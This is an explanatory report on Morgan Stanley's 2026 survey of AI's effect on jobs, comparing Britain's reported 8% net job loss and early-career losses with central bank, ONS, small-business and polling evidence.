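# Morgan Stanley's 2026 AI survey and early-career jobs in Britain

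## What did Morgan Stanley ask, and what did British firms report?

In its 2026 AI survey, Morgan Stanley asked company executives how artificial intelligence had affected jobs and productivity at their own firms over the previous 12 months. The American investment bank surveyed only firms that had used AI for at least a year, in five industries and five countries, and sent the results to its clients in January 2026. British firms reported the worst employment figures, with a net loss of 8% of jobs. They had cut or left unfilled about a quarter of their roles because of AI, and had hired less than firms elsewhere. Early-career jobs, meaning those for people in roughly the first five years of working life, were the most likely to go.

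Morgan Stanley published its figures when young people in Britain were already struggling to find work. Youth unemployment had reached 13.7% in the three months to November 2025, the highest rate since 2020, and vacancies across the economy had fallen by more than a third since 2022. Employers were also paying more for each worker after large rises in the minimum wage and in employer National Insurance, a payroll tax. A firm may stop recruiting juniors because software now does their work, or because each recruit costs more and sales are flat. The job figures look much the same in both cases, so the bank's exact questions matter.

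### How the bank ran the survey

The survey grew out of desk research. In the summer of 2025 the bank's analysts had estimated that AI would affect about 90% of occupations to some degree, mostly by changing the tasks within a job. Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI's Rate of Change*, describe the survey as a follow-up to that estimate. AlphaWise, the bank's survey and data unit, went to companies in the five industry groups where the analysts thought automation would create the most value:

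- consumer staples distribution and retail
- real estate management and development
- transportation
- healthcare equipment and services
- automobiles and components

These are stock-market categories, and some are broader than they sound. The same report's share lists class Walmart as consumer staples distribution, Uber as transportation, and the American health insurer UnitedHealth as healthcare equipment and services. The five categories don't include banks, software companies or professional services firms, which Morgan Stanley surveyed later in the year.

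The original report is dated 15 January 2026. It became public on 26 January through a Bloomberg story, which Insurance Journal republished, and most of what the British press knew about the survey came from that story. The bank published its own short account on 5 February. Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026) describes a sample of 935 executives "in the U.S., Germany, Japan and Australia", a list that omits Britain.

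The omission looks like a slip. Six days later Byrd and colleagues named the US, the UK, Germany, Japan and Australia as the countries in the survey and charted British results beside the other four. Rachel Fletcher, the bank's head of European sustainability research and a co-author of the original report, gave the same five countries in a podcast on 20 February (Fletcher (2026), in *AI at Work*). The trade site ITPro, in *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”*, listed only the other four countries but also reported British results. It is unclear whether the 935 executives include the British ones. If they do, and if the bank sampled the five countries evenly, about 187 were British, but the summary gives no breakdown by country.

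Because of the one-year condition, the bank left out firms that had not adopted AI or had only just begun. Fletcher says most of the firms it surveyed had used AI for more than two years. The 8% therefore applies to experienced users of AI in five industries, not to British employers in general. Fletcher calls the results a downside case.

Morgan Stanley's February report also included a separate set of workforce forecasts. In December 2025 the bank asked its own share analysts how they expected AI to affect the roughly 3,600 companies they follow. The analysts expected a smaller workforce within 12 to 24 months at 37% of European companies, compared with 14% in North America and 13% in Japan. Unlike the 8%, which executives said had already happened at their own firms, these figures are outsiders' forecasts about listed companies.

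### What counts as a lost job

Executives sorted the positions in their firms by what AI adoption had done to them over the 12 months. Byrd and colleagues show seven outcomes, with these shares for all countries together:

| Outcome | Share of positions (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15 |
| Eliminated | 11 |
| Not backfilled | 12 |
| New hires | 18 |
| Retrained | 27 |
| Redeployed | 16 |
| Other | 2 |

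An eliminated role is one that the firm abolished. A role is "not backfilled" when its holder leaves and the firm does not look for a replacement, so that a job disappears without a dismissal. New hires are people whom the firm took on and whose recruitment it puts down to AI. The bank adds the first two quantities and subtracts the third:

net job loss = eliminated + not backfilled − new hires

The all-country figures give 11 + 12 − 18 = 5. The bank reports 4%, presumably because it subtracted before rounding.

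For Britain, Morgan Stanley reports 23% for eliminated and unfilled roles together and 15% for new hires, a net loss of 8%. At those rates, a firm with 1,000 posts would abolish or leave empty 230 of them over the year because of AI and recruit 150 people because of AI, ending with 80 fewer posts. The phrase "about a quarter of roles" comes from the 23%, which leaves out the new hires, so on its own it sounds far more drastic than the net result.

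It also does not mean 230 dismissals. Across all countries, slightly more than half of the lost posts were left unfilled after somebody had vacated them anyway, and Fletcher says that unfilled posts were especially common in Britain. Leaving a post unfilled puts nobody out of work, but it removes an opening for people who would have applied.

The base for the percentages is not entirely clear. The seven shares add up to 101 because of rounding, so new hires and losses both seem to be shares of all the positions the executive was accounting for, old and new. On that reading, the British firm's 1,000 positions already include the 150 new ones, so it would have begun the year with 850 positions and finished with 770, a fall of a little over 9%. The bank does not make this adjustment. The 8% is most safely read as a difference in percentage points between the losses that firms attribute to AI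 and the hires they attribute to it.

In the same table, retraining was the most frequent outcome, and only 15% of positions saw no change. Byrd and colleagues group the unchanged, retrained and redeployed positions as "retained staff". They put the total at 56%, although the rounded figures add up to 58%.

The bank's earlier analysis had pointed to a positive effect of AI on employment, and Stephen Byrd, who heads its thematic research, said the size of the net loss "surprised us".

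### Britain beside the other four countries

Byrd and colleagues give the two components for each country, and the British result looks rather different once they stand side by side.

| Country | Eliminated or not backfilled (%) | New hires (%) | Net change in jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23 | 15 | −8 |
| Japan | 24 | 17 | −7 |
| Germany | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| Australia | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| US | 17 | 19 | +2 |

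British firms stood out for their low hiring. They reported new hires of 15%, the lowest figure among the five countries. Their cuts, at 23%, were one percentage point lower than those in Japan, Germany and Australia, and only American firms reported clearly smaller cuts. If British firms had made the same cuts but hired at the German or Australian rate, their net loss would have been 3%, smaller than Germany's.

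The other four countries average a little over 22% for losses and 19% for hires, a net loss of about 3¼%, compared with 8% in Britain. Weaker hiring accounts for four points of the nearly five-point gap, and heavier cuts for less than one. Fletcher also attributes the British result mainly to the low level of new hires, along with the many unfilled posts, and says higher labour costs may have amplified it. The survey's most quoted finding about Britain therefore mostly reflects weak recruitment rather than faster job losses.

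The comparison with the United States is an exception. American firms hired four points more than British ones and lost six points fewer, so cuts account for more of the gap between the British net loss of 8% and the American net gain of 2%. America is the outlier because it cut so few staff, though a reader who saw only the two net figures would think Britain was the outlier in cuts.

Bloomberg described Britain's 8% net loss as twice the international average of 4%, but that average includes Britain. Byrd and colleagues say so when they list the five countries behind the 4%, and the simple mean of the five net losses is consistent with this, at 4.2% if the American gain counts as a negative loss. Britain's loss is nearly two and a half times the average for the other four countries, so the usual description slightly understates the gap. The American gain also lowers the average considerably,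 since Germany, Japan and Australia together average 5%.

Japan's result deserves more attention than it got. Its net loss of 7% was one point smaller than Britain's. The figures are rounded to whole numbers and each country had a few hundred respondents at most, so a one-point gap is weak evidence for a ranking. It is safer to say that Britain and Japan both did badly than that Britain came last.

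### Productivity

The bank asked the same executives how much AI had raised their firms' productivity, and the average answer was 11.5%. Nearly half of the firms put the gain between 1% and 10%, about a third between 11% and 20%, and 14% above 20%. Healthcare firms reported the largest gains and real estate firms the smallest.

Accounts of the British figure differ. Bloomberg gave 11.5% for Britain, which was also the average for all five countries. Fletcher put the gain for European firms at 10 to 11%. Both can be true if Fletcher meant Britain and Germany together, since Germany had the smallest gain of any country and would have lowered their average. Alternatively, Bloomberg may have reported the five-country average as the British figure. Either way, the gain for British firms was close to the American figure of 10.8% and below Japan's 12% and Australia's 14%.

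These numbers don't explain why Britain lost more jobs. Australia had the largest productivity gain, but its net job loss was half of Britain's. Germany had the smallest gain and lost the same share of jobs as Australia. American firms reported nearly the same gain from AI as British ones, yet they added staff. Five countries are too few to prove much, but a firm that gets more out of each worker can cut staff or produce more, and executives in different countries seem to have chosen differently.

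### Industries and firm sizes

Across the five countries, the car industry had the highest net job loss, at 10%, while real estate firms reported a net gain of 1%. In the bank's figures for Europe, which combine Britain and Germany, car firms had a net loss of 13%. Real estate, healthcare and consumer staples each lost 6 to 7%, and transport had the smallest loss, at 3%.

The real estate figures are odd. The industry showed a small gain overall while British and German firms lost 6 or 7% of posts, so firms in the other three countries must have added a fair number. The European figure for cars is easier to explain. Fletcher suggests that it may reflect persistently weak sales as well as cost-cutting with AI. Because the bank combined the British and German results, they don't show which industries drove the 8% figure for Britain.

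Firm size made a bigger difference than industry. The figures below cover all countries.

| Number of staff | Eliminated (%) | Not backfilled (%) | New hires (%) | Net change in jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 2 | 4 | 10 | +4 |
| 50 to 249 | 10 | 8 | 17 | −1 |
| 250 to 500 | 13 | 12 | 20 | −5 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 11 | 21 | 17 | −15 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 14 | 10 | 20 | −5 |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 15 | 19 | −5 |

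(The net figures are the bank's own and differ by a point in places from what the rounded columns give.)

Job losses in the survey did not rise steadily with company size. Very small firms kept nearly all their staff and grew. Firms with 501 to 1,000 staff had a net loss of 15%, while those with 250 to 500 and those with more than 10,000 each had a net loss of 5%. Morgan Stanley's public summary cites the 15% figure to illustrate its statement that job cuts were more pronounced in larger corporations, which is true when they are compared with very small firms but does not hold among the larger firms themselves.

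The firms in that band also eliminated a typical share of posts (11%, exactly the survey average), but they left 21% unfilled, far more than firms of any other size. Something about companies of several hundred people may make it easy to let vacancies lapse. Equally, the band may have contained few respondents, a handful of whom had a hard year. A single spike with ordinary results in the size bands on either side is weak evidence for any theory about company size.

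Britain may have come out worst because of the sizes of the firms Morgan Stanley surveyed there. Oversampling firms with 501 to 1,000 staff would not produce the British pattern, because their losses come from unfilled posts and they hired at close to the normal rate. Oversampling very small firms would lower hiring, but it would also lower cuts, and British cuts were at an ordinary level. A mixture of the two could produce the pattern, and this can't be ruled out without the British results by firm size.

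### The second survey

A follow-up survey, which the bank calls Wave 2, was reported in May 2026. It covered industries that the first survey had left out and that most people would first associate with AI: banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. According to Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses*, over 12 months firms in these industries had eliminated 12% of roles, left 15% unfilled and made new hires equal to 22%, for a net loss of 5%.

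Gross losses were higher than in the first survey, at 27% compared with 23%, but hires were also higher, at 22% compared with 18%, so the net loss was almost the same. White-collar and technology firms seem to have been replacing old posts with new ones faster than retailers and car makers, without shrinking much faster. Unfilled posts again outnumbered eliminated ones, by a wider margin than before.

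British firms reported a net job loss of 6%. German firms reported a net gain of 1%, compared with a 4% loss in the first survey. Neither change is evidence of a trend over time, because the two surveys covered different industries.

Britain is one point from the average here, compared with four before. The bank is accordingly cautious, stating that across both surveys Britain "remains among the most impacted in terms of net job losses" rather than saying it ranks last. The published British figure is only a net one, so it is not known whether low hiring was again the reason for it.

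The average productivity gain in the second survey was 9.6%, lower than in the first, and British firms reported the highest of any country at 10.3%. The bank's European strategists take this to mean that AI is spreading faster through British companies and that managers there are more intent on efficiency. That would be consistent with AI both raising output per worker and reducing employment in Britain. It fits the first survey less well, because Australia had the largest productivity gains in that survey and Britain's job losses came mostly from firms not hiring people.

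## Which workers does the study mean by early-career?

Published accounts of the first survey differ on which workers lost the most jobs. Bloomberg, in the story that Insurance Journal republished, reported that employers in Britain were most likely to cut "early-career jobs requiring two to five years of ...". Ten days later, Morgan Stanley wrote in its own summary that losses across the survey were highest among "early-career employees, or those with no previous experience". Two British trade sites named a third group, mid-career professionals with two to ten years' experience. HRreview's *AI leaves UK ‘with fewer jobs than it creates’ as hiring slows* described them as "the most likely to see their roles eliminated or restructured". Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* also reported the heaviest losses in this group, "defined in the research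 as those with between two and ten years’ experience".

The difference matters most to people looking for a first job. Cuts to jobs that need no experience would remove openings they could have applied for, while cuts to jobs that require two years' experience would hurt them only indirectly, because those jobs were never open to them.

### Can the accounts be reconciled?

The bank's sentence is ambiguous. Its "or" could introduce a definition, so that early-career means having no previous experience, or it could join two groups that both suffered heavy job losses. The rest of the summary supports the first reading. In its key points, the bank wrote that job cuts "affect mostly entry-level employees", and it treated workers with two to ten years' experience separately, as the group firms most often retrained or redeployed. Byrd and colleagues make the same distinction when discussing Japan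 and Australia, contrasting early-career roles with "mid level employees".

Even on that reading, Bloomberg and the bank may both be right, because Bloomberg was describing Britain and the bank was describing all five countries. Losses could have been highest among complete beginners across the five countries, but highest in Britain among people with a few years' experience. The bank's reference to "a consistent pattern across sectors and regions" doesn't rule this out, because it was about retraining and redeployment.

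HCAMag's *AI job cuts hit UK hardest* applies the two-to-five-year finding to all the countries surveyed, which would directly contradict the bank. But the article repeats Bloomberg's vacancy analysis and its quotation from the head of a Chelmsford mortgage firm, so the writer probably worked from the Bloomberg story and widened the claim by accident.

The survey's experience bands would largely show which workers count as early-career, but Morgan Stanley's public summary does not list them. Byrd and colleagues reproduce charts by country and company size but none by experience. The bands are presumably in the report that went to clients on 15 January. The published findings have breaks at two, five and ten years, which suggests bands something like under two years, two to five, five to ten and over ten, perhaps with a separate band for no experience.

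If so, the trade sites' "two to ten years" would combine two bands, and their claim about losses could be a looser version of Bloomberg's British result. Or their writers may have also attributed the highest losses to the group that the bank singled out for retraining. HRreview and Workplace Insight describe this group in such similar terms that they may have relied on a single source, which makes their agreement weak evidence.

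Bloomberg's phrase describes what a job requires, while the bank's describes the people who do it, so an unfilled post can fall into different bands depending on which is used. For example, if a graduate leaves a job that needs no experience after three years and the firm decides that AI can cover the work, the loss falls in the two-to-five-year band when classified by the worker's experience. It is an entry-level loss when classified by the job's requirements, and next year's graduates have one opening fewer. None of the published accounts explains how executives classified unfilled posts. Since Britain had so many of them, the method of classification alone could shift British losses from one band to another.

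For the five countries together, the bank's account is the better guide because the bank had the data and wrote the account itself. For Britain, only Bloomberg reports a finding for a specific experience band. The only description that fits both is people in roughly their first five years of work, which still covers two groups with different problems.

### Losing posts and being retrained

The trade sites describe the same workers as most likely to lose their roles and most likely to be kept on in some other way. Both can be true because the survey also counted unchanged positions, and a group with few of those can have high figures for both losses and retraining.

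The bank's results by company size show that one group can have higher shares than another of both lost positions and retrained or redeployed ones. Byrd and colleagues report that at firms with more than 10,000 staff, 24% of positions were eliminated or unfilled and 47% were retrained or redeployed. At firms with fewer than 50 staff, the figures were 6% and 45%. Both shares were higher at the largest firms because only 9% of their positions had seen no change, compared with 35% at the smallest. Workers with two to ten years' experience could show the same pattern if AI had altered nearly all of their jobs.

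Job loss and retraining usually happen to different people. One analyst may lose their job while another in the same experience band learns to check the new software's output. So even when many workers in a band are retrained, that does little for those who lost their jobs.

Both trade sites also say that firms "rehired" people in this group. The survey had no "rehired" outcome, and the nearest was "new hires". If that is what the writers meant, a firm that lays off one analyst and recruits another from a competitor would add to both the job losses and the new hires, though the first analyst would still be out of work.

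Byrd and colleagues slightly overstate the survey's findings when they write that mid-level employees showed the greatest "capacity" for retraining and redeployment. Executives reported what their firms had done with these workers, which is weaker evidence of how well the workers can adapt. Beginners may also score low because they have no earlier role to be retrained from, and a firm may count their training as ordinary induction.

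### Experience in the second survey

Pound Sterling Live reports that in the second survey, of banks, technology companies and professional services firms, employees with less than ten years' experience were the most exposed to having their positions eliminated or left unfilled. Firms were slowing replacement hiring, particularly for junior and early-career roles. They expected candidates with two to ten years' experience to remain the most attractive hires over the following year.

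"Less than ten years" covers both a trainee in their first week and a manager in their early thirties. It also includes the two-to-ten-year group, so the people firms most wanted to recruit were part of the group that had lost the most posts. Beginners may have lost most of those posts, raising the figure for everyone under ten years, or firms may have cut experienced juniors in some departments while seeking them in others. The combined figure doesn't show which happened. The losses were also in the previous 12 months, while the hiring preferences were for the next 12.

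Pound Sterling Live adds that graduate hiring "remains relatively resilient at around 40%", but does not explain what the percentage measures. It could be the share of firms that expect to recruit graduates, the share that see graduates as attractive recruits, or the share of all recruits who will be graduates. The article's preceding sentence is about firms' preferences for the coming year, so a share of firms seems most likely. In that case, a firm that cut its graduate intake from 50 to five could still count towards the 40%.

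"Resilient" implies a comparison with an earlier figure, but the article doesn't give one, or a separate figure for Britain. The 40% is therefore poor evidence that British graduate recruitment is holding up, and it does not mean that 40% of graduates found jobs.

### A graduate, an analyst and a shop worker

The table shows how the categories apply to a new graduate with no work experience, an analyst three years into the job and an 18-year-old in a first job at a supermarket. It assumes that the graduate and the analyst are in industries covered by the relevant survey.

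| Finding | New graduate | Analyst, three years in | Shop worker, 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, all countries: highest losses among people with no previous experience | Yes | No | Yes |
| First survey, Britain: cuts likeliest in jobs requiring two to five years | No | Yes | No |
| First survey: two to ten years most often retrained or redeployed | No | Yes | No |
| Second survey: under ten years most exposed to losses | Yes | Yes | Industry not covered |
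| Second survey: two to ten years most attractive to recruiters | No | Yes | Industry not covered |
| Second survey: graduate hiring "around 40%" | Yes | No | No |

Four of the six findings cover the analyst. This person is in the band that British firms were most likely to cut, but also in the band that firms most often retrained and most wanted to hire. With three years' experience, the analyst is early-career in Bloomberg's story and mid-career in the trade reports. The first survey applies to an analyst at a property company, and the second to one at a bank.

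The main evidence for the new graduate is the bank's finding about people with no previous experience, which covers all five countries. Bloomberg's British finding does not apply directly. Many real graduates are harder to classify than the one in the table. Executives may or may not have counted a year on an industrial placement, or three years of weekend work in a café, as previous experience.

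The first survey covers the shop worker only because the shop is a supermarket. One of the five industries is consumer staples distribution and retail, meaning sellers of food and other everyday goods. Press accounts call it "consumer staples and retail", which sounds as if it includes all high-street shops. Byrd and colleagues list the clothing chain Next in a separate category, consumer discretionary retail. Neither survey covered that category, so the bank's evidence does not include young shop workers at Next.

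"Early-career" refers to time spent in work, "entry-level" to what a post requires, "graduate" to a qualification and "young" to age, so the labels don't always cover the same people. A 45-year-old who leaves the army and starts as a bookkeeper is in an entry-level post but is not young. A 23-year-old who left school at 16 may have seven years' experience, enough to count as mid-career in the trade reports, and still appear in the youth unemployment figures after losing a job.

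*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of American payroll records, defines early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25 and also calls them entry-level workers. This range groups a 22-year-old graduate with a 25-year-old analyst, whom Morgan Stanley's bands separate, and excludes 18-year-olds. A fall in employment at those ages could come from firms hiring fewer beginners or cutting people with three years' experience, so the American study can't show which account of the British results is correct.

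The press coverage switches between these groups with little warning. Bloomberg's story gives Britain's youth unemployment rate, which covers people aged 16 to 24, and two paragraphs later reports the cuts to jobs requiring two to five years' experience. Many of the unemployed people counted in that rate could not have applied for those jobs. Fletcher is more careful and mentions youth unemployment as part of the general weakness that may have made the British results worse. The survey sorted workers by experience, and its published results include no breakdown by age.

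### Rankings without shares

The public accounts all rank the groups by posts lost, but none gives the share of lost posts that were early-career. The bank's phrase "mostly entry-level employees" suggests a majority, but the fuller sentence in the same summary supports only the claim that losses were highest in that group. Morgan Stanley refers to the "number of roles" lost, but it is unclear whether it compared raw numbers or rates within each group.

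If the study compared rates, the group with the highest rate could still account for only a small part of the total. An invented firm with 1,000 posts would lose 230 of them at the British average of 23%.

| Experience | Posts | Share lost (%) | Posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Two to ten years | 400 | 25 | 100 |
| Over ten years | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 23 | 230 |

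Beginners have the highest rate of loss here, but they held only 13% of the lost posts. If beginners instead held 400 of the 1,000 posts, as they might in a supermarket chain, and the firm lost 160 of those and 70 others, the total would still be 230. Beginners would still rank first, so both firms fit the published ranking, but in the second firm they would account for 70% of the losses.

The ranking also leaves out recruitment. The 8% net loss in Britain takes new hires into account, but the early-career finding covers only posts that firms eliminated or left unfilled. A firm that lost 30 junior posts to AI and recruited 35 juniors because of AI would have more juniors than before, but juniors could still top its list of losses. Since British firms reported unusually low hiring, the most useful additional figures would be new hires by experience level.

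## Do the survey's figures hold up against other evidence from employers?

Most other surveys of British employers support Morgan Stanley on the direction of AI's effect, but not on its size. Few firms have seen any change in staff numbers because of AI, and those that have are more likely to have shrunk than grown. In the most comparable survey, British executives put the total effect at 0.14% of their staff over three years, compared with the bank's 8% in one year. Some of the gap comes from the kinds of firm that answered, but the way the bank asked its question probably explains more of it.

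### Limits of the bank's method

Morgan Stanley estimates that full adoption of AI could eventually bring benefits worth more than 100% of a year's pre-tax earnings in three of the first survey's five industries (consumer staples retail, real estate and transport). Choosing such industries, and only experienced users of AI within them, suits investors who want an early look at how AI affects a company, but it also makes large effects more likely than in an ordinary sample of employers.

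Executives had to judge for themselves which changes AI had caused. A firm of 100 people might lose ten during the year and replace six, while sales are flat, payroll taxes have gone up, and the accounts department has a new AI system. How many of the four empty posts are due to AI depends on how many the firm would have filled without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing similar firms with and without the technology. The bank surveyed no firms without AI, so it can't say how many posts a comparable retailer or haulier lost in the same year for other reasons.

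The bank has also not published its British sample size or a margin of error. An even split between countries would give 187 British firms. If the net change in jobs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across those firms, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × 20 ÷ √187, or about 3 points either way, and the British loss would be between 5% and 11%. The margin on the difference between two countries with samples of that size would be about 4 points, the same as the gap between Britain and Germany. Sampling error of this size could change the country rankings, but it could not turn a loss near zero into one of 8%.

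Stephen Byrd said the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario for workforce impact" and called them an early warning of what could happen as the technology improves. According to Morgan Stanley, he also thought it too early to say definitively that AI was one of the main causes of recent changes in the labour market. Fletcher made much the same point with the phrase "downside case".

The survey's figures are a worst case only for the present. The surveyed firms are probably ahead of most others in using AI, so their job losses should be larger than the average employer's today. Average losses could reach that level later if other firms catch up.

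### What 8% would mean for the whole country

Britain has roughly 30 million employees on payrolls. If every employer had lost 8% of its jobs to AI in a year, the country would have lost about 2.4 million jobs.

The actual fall in employment was far smaller. In the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026), firms surveyed in the three months to January reported that their employment had fallen by 0.6% over the year, from all causes. Applied to 30 million employees, that is about 180,000 jobs. Unemployment rose on a similar scale. The Work Foundation's *Labour market remains in precarious position* (2026), a Lancaster University think tank's response to the official figures for June, put the rise at 124,000 people over a year.

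If AI had removed 2.4 million jobs, employers would have needed to create more than 2.2 million others during a weak year for the total to fall by only 180,000.

The bank never applied its figure to the whole economy, and data on AI use show that it shouldn't be applied that way. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI. Only 10% of those used it extensively, which is around 3.5% of all businesses of that size.

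If they also employed 3.5% of workers, or about a million people, an 8% loss among them would come to 84,000 jobs, few enough to go unnoticed in the national totals. If the 8% applied to all businesses that used any AI, and they employed 35% of workers, the loss would be 840,000 jobs, which would be hard to miss. (The true share of workers is probably higher, since 49% of businesses with 250 or more staff used AI.) The bank's figure could be accurate for a fairly small group of committed users, but it is much less plausible for all businesses that use AI.

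### The central banks' survey

The best comparison comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) from the American National Bureau of Economic Research. The team asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, around the time Morgan Stanley was reporting its first survey. For Britain they used the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which gets about 2,500 responses a month. More than 90% of its respondents are chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers.

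| | Morgan Stanley, first survey | Yotzov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 935 executives | Nearly 6,000 executives |
| Industries | Five, chosen for their exposure to AI | Whole economy |
| Use of AI | At least one year | Users and non-users |
| Period | 12 months | Three years |
| Task for the executive | Sort positions into seven outcomes | Choose one of five effects on staff numbers |
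| Net effect on British jobs | −8% | −0.14% |
| Productivity gain, all countries | 11.5% | 0.29% |

On average across the four countries, over 90% of executives reported that AI had had no effect on staff numbers in three years. In Britain the share was 89%. The other executives reported a small rise or fall, of up to 5%, or a large one, of more than 5%. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted small effects as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%. The average effect was −0.09% for American firms, +0.07% for German firms and +0.32% for Australian firms. Britain had the worst result, as it did in the first survey, although the differences are tiny.

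The gap is harder to explain because the periods differ. Three years should normally include more job losses than one, unless AI created jobs before it began to remove them.

Including firms without AI lowers the average loss only slightly. In the British panel, 71% of firms used AI. If the whole effect occurred at those firms, their average loss was about 0.2% (0.14 ÷ 0.71). The bank's one-year condition also explains little of the gap with its figure, because 61% of the panel's firms were already using AI in early 2025, so most of the users at the end of the year must have had most of a year's experience.

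Differences between industries don't seem to explain the gap either. Across British sectors, the average effects in the panel ranged from a gain of 0.1% in construction to losses of 0.4% in transport and storage and in accommodation and food, all far from the survey's 8%. However, the panel's sectors are broader than the bank's, so their averages could conceal larger losses in parts of retail or car-making.

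The 7.5% figure for large effects could understate job losses, since a firm that had lost half its staff would count as having lost 7.5%. But only 11% of British firms reported any effect at all. Even if all of them used AI and had cut jobs, they would make up about 15% of AI users, and each would have had to lose about half its workforce to AI to produce an average loss of 8% among users.

The remaining possible explanations for the difference are how extensively firms use AI and what the surveys asked. In the British panel, a firm counts as a user if it generates text with a chatbot. Morgan Stanley may have surveyed firms that used AI much more extensively, but it has not published how they used it.

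The bank's question may also have led executives to count changes that had little to do with AI. Across the five countries, executives reported lost posts equal to 23% of positions and new hires equal to 18%. Many firms could plausibly have that many departures and recruits in a year for all reasons combined. If some executives counted everyone who had left and everyone who had joined, the survey would attribute their firms' overall change in size to AI.

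The central banks' question has the opposite weakness. "No impact" is an easy answer for a busy finance director, who might well choose it at a firm of 400 people that had left two posts empty because of AI. The question also covers only total staff numbers, so a firm that took on five fewer trainees and five more engineers would correctly report no effect. The survey would then miss the drop in trainee hiring, the change that matters most to a young applicant.

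The two surveys disagree about productivity as well as jobs. Executives in the bank's survey reported an average gain of 11.5% in a year, about 40 times the gain that Yotzov and colleagues found over three years. The most likely reason for such large differences on both subjects is that the surveys reached different kinds of respondents or led them to answer differently.

How each survey recruited executives may also matter. The British panel's staff recruit people by telephone, confirm their position and company, and don't pay them. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups can attract impostors, and cite one study in which impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents. Morgan Stanley has not said publicly how it recruited the executives it surveyed or whether it paid them, so outsiders can't tell whether its survey had this problem.

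Members of the British panel have also forecast their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead fairly accurately for nearly a decade. That is good evidence that they know their firms, though not that they can separate the effects of AI from those of other factors. For British employers as a whole, 0.14% is a much better estimate than 8%, though it is probably somewhat too low for the firms that use AI most.

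### Light and heavy users

*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) found a larger effect among firms that had gone further in adopting AI. It separated firms that used only generic tools, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, from those with bespoke systems. The data came from a British Chambers of Commerce survey that received 672 usable responses in January and February 2026, the great majority from firms with 1 to 250 staff. The results are not weighted to represent all small firms.

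Firms were asked whether the size of their workforce had changed over the past 12 months "as a direct result of AI", a period close to the one in the bank's question. About a fifth of firms with bespoke systems had reduced staff, compared with around 3% of those with only generic tools. The difference remained after the authors allowed for industry, region, size and growth prospects.

Only 65 firms had bespoke systems, so the fifth that reported cuts is about 13 firms, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. These firms chose the "slight" option, which meant a reduction of 1 to 10%. If each had cut the full 10%, the average loss across all the bespoke users would have been about 2%, a quarter of the bank's British figure. Cuts of 5% would make it 1%.

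Bespoke AI systems may not have caused the cuts. Bharier and colleagues point out that a firm already planning to shrink may commission such a system as part of the plan. Either way, firms with bespoke AI had about three times the odds of having restructured jobs, and restructuring was associated with lower headcount.

At the 12 firms that used AI most heavily, it did at least as much of the work as people did. Unlike other users, none of the 12 had reduced its staff, and five expected AI to increase their headcount in the coming year. They tended to be small, fast-growing businesses that seem to have built their work around AI from the beginning. Twelve firms are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the result resembles the bank's finding that firms with fewer than 50 staff had gained jobs.

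Official figures also show few job losses among AI users. In the ONS's June survey, medium-sized firms were the most likely to report that AI had lowered their headcount, at just under 7%. Among businesses that used AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change in headcount, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase. Most of the rest were unsure or thought the question didn't apply, so the true share with losses could be higher.

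The ONS found that 35% of businesses used AI, while the central banks found that 71% did. The ONS attributes the gap partly to measurement, because surveys of senior executives tend to count any use of AI anywhere in the firm. An executive may count a marketing assistant's use of an image generator as adoption even if the person filling in the official form would not.

De Lima, Johnston and Malin, of the data company S&P Global, reported a figure of −6 points for AI's effect on employment in Britain over 12 months. This does not confirm the net job loss of 6% that British firms reported in the bank's second survey, because the S&P figure is based on the number of firms, not jobs. It is the percentage of firms that had added staff because of AI minus the percentage that had reduced staff. If 4% of firms had each hired one person and 10% had each cut one, the figure would be −6, while the loss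 of jobs might be a tiny fraction of 1%. The cuts in Britain were in administration, customer service and finance.

### Polls about entry-level jobs

Surveys of total headcount can miss a shift away from junior staff. The results of polls specifically about entry-level jobs look much worse for young people.

The polling company Survation asked 1,001 senior business leaders in May 2026 what their organisations had done over the previous 12 months. The Work Foundation's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis* reports that 36% had reduced the number of entry-level jobs available to people aged 16 to 24, and 43% had invested in AI or automation that had reduced entry-level roles.

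| Size of employer | Reduced entry-level jobs (%) | Invested in AI or automation that reduced entry-level roles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 50 staff) | 24 | 24 |
| Medium | 48 | 58 |
| Large (250 or more) | 46 | 60 |
| All | 36 | 43 |

(The 58% for medium-sized employers comes from a news report by Euronext (2026).)

The two columns are hard to reconcile, because at least 14% of large employers must have reported that AI or automation had reduced their entry-level roles without reporting that they had reduced entry-level jobs. Some may have added other junior posts to make up for those they automated. The wording also combines an investment and its consequence in one statement, so a manager might agree just because the firm had bought AI software. "Automation" also covers self-service tills and warehouse machinery, which have been replacing junior work for far longer than chatbots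 have.

The 60% is a share of all large employers, not just those that made cuts. It also counts firms rather than jobs. A company that took on one fewer apprentice has the same weight as one that closed a graduate scheme with 200 places, so the poll can't show how many entry-level jobs AI has removed. The Work Foundation's *First steps*, an article on the same poll, cautions against blaming the recent weakness in hiring on AI alone.

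Learning News (2026) reports that 19% of employers in the Open University's annual Business Barometer survey had reduced recruitment into early-career roles, and that 42% of those named AI and the automation of entry-level work as a factor. That is about 8% of all employers, less than a fifth of the Work Foundation's 43%. The 8% includes only firms that had cut early-career recruitment and named AI as one of the reasons, which is a stricter test than agreeing with a single statement.

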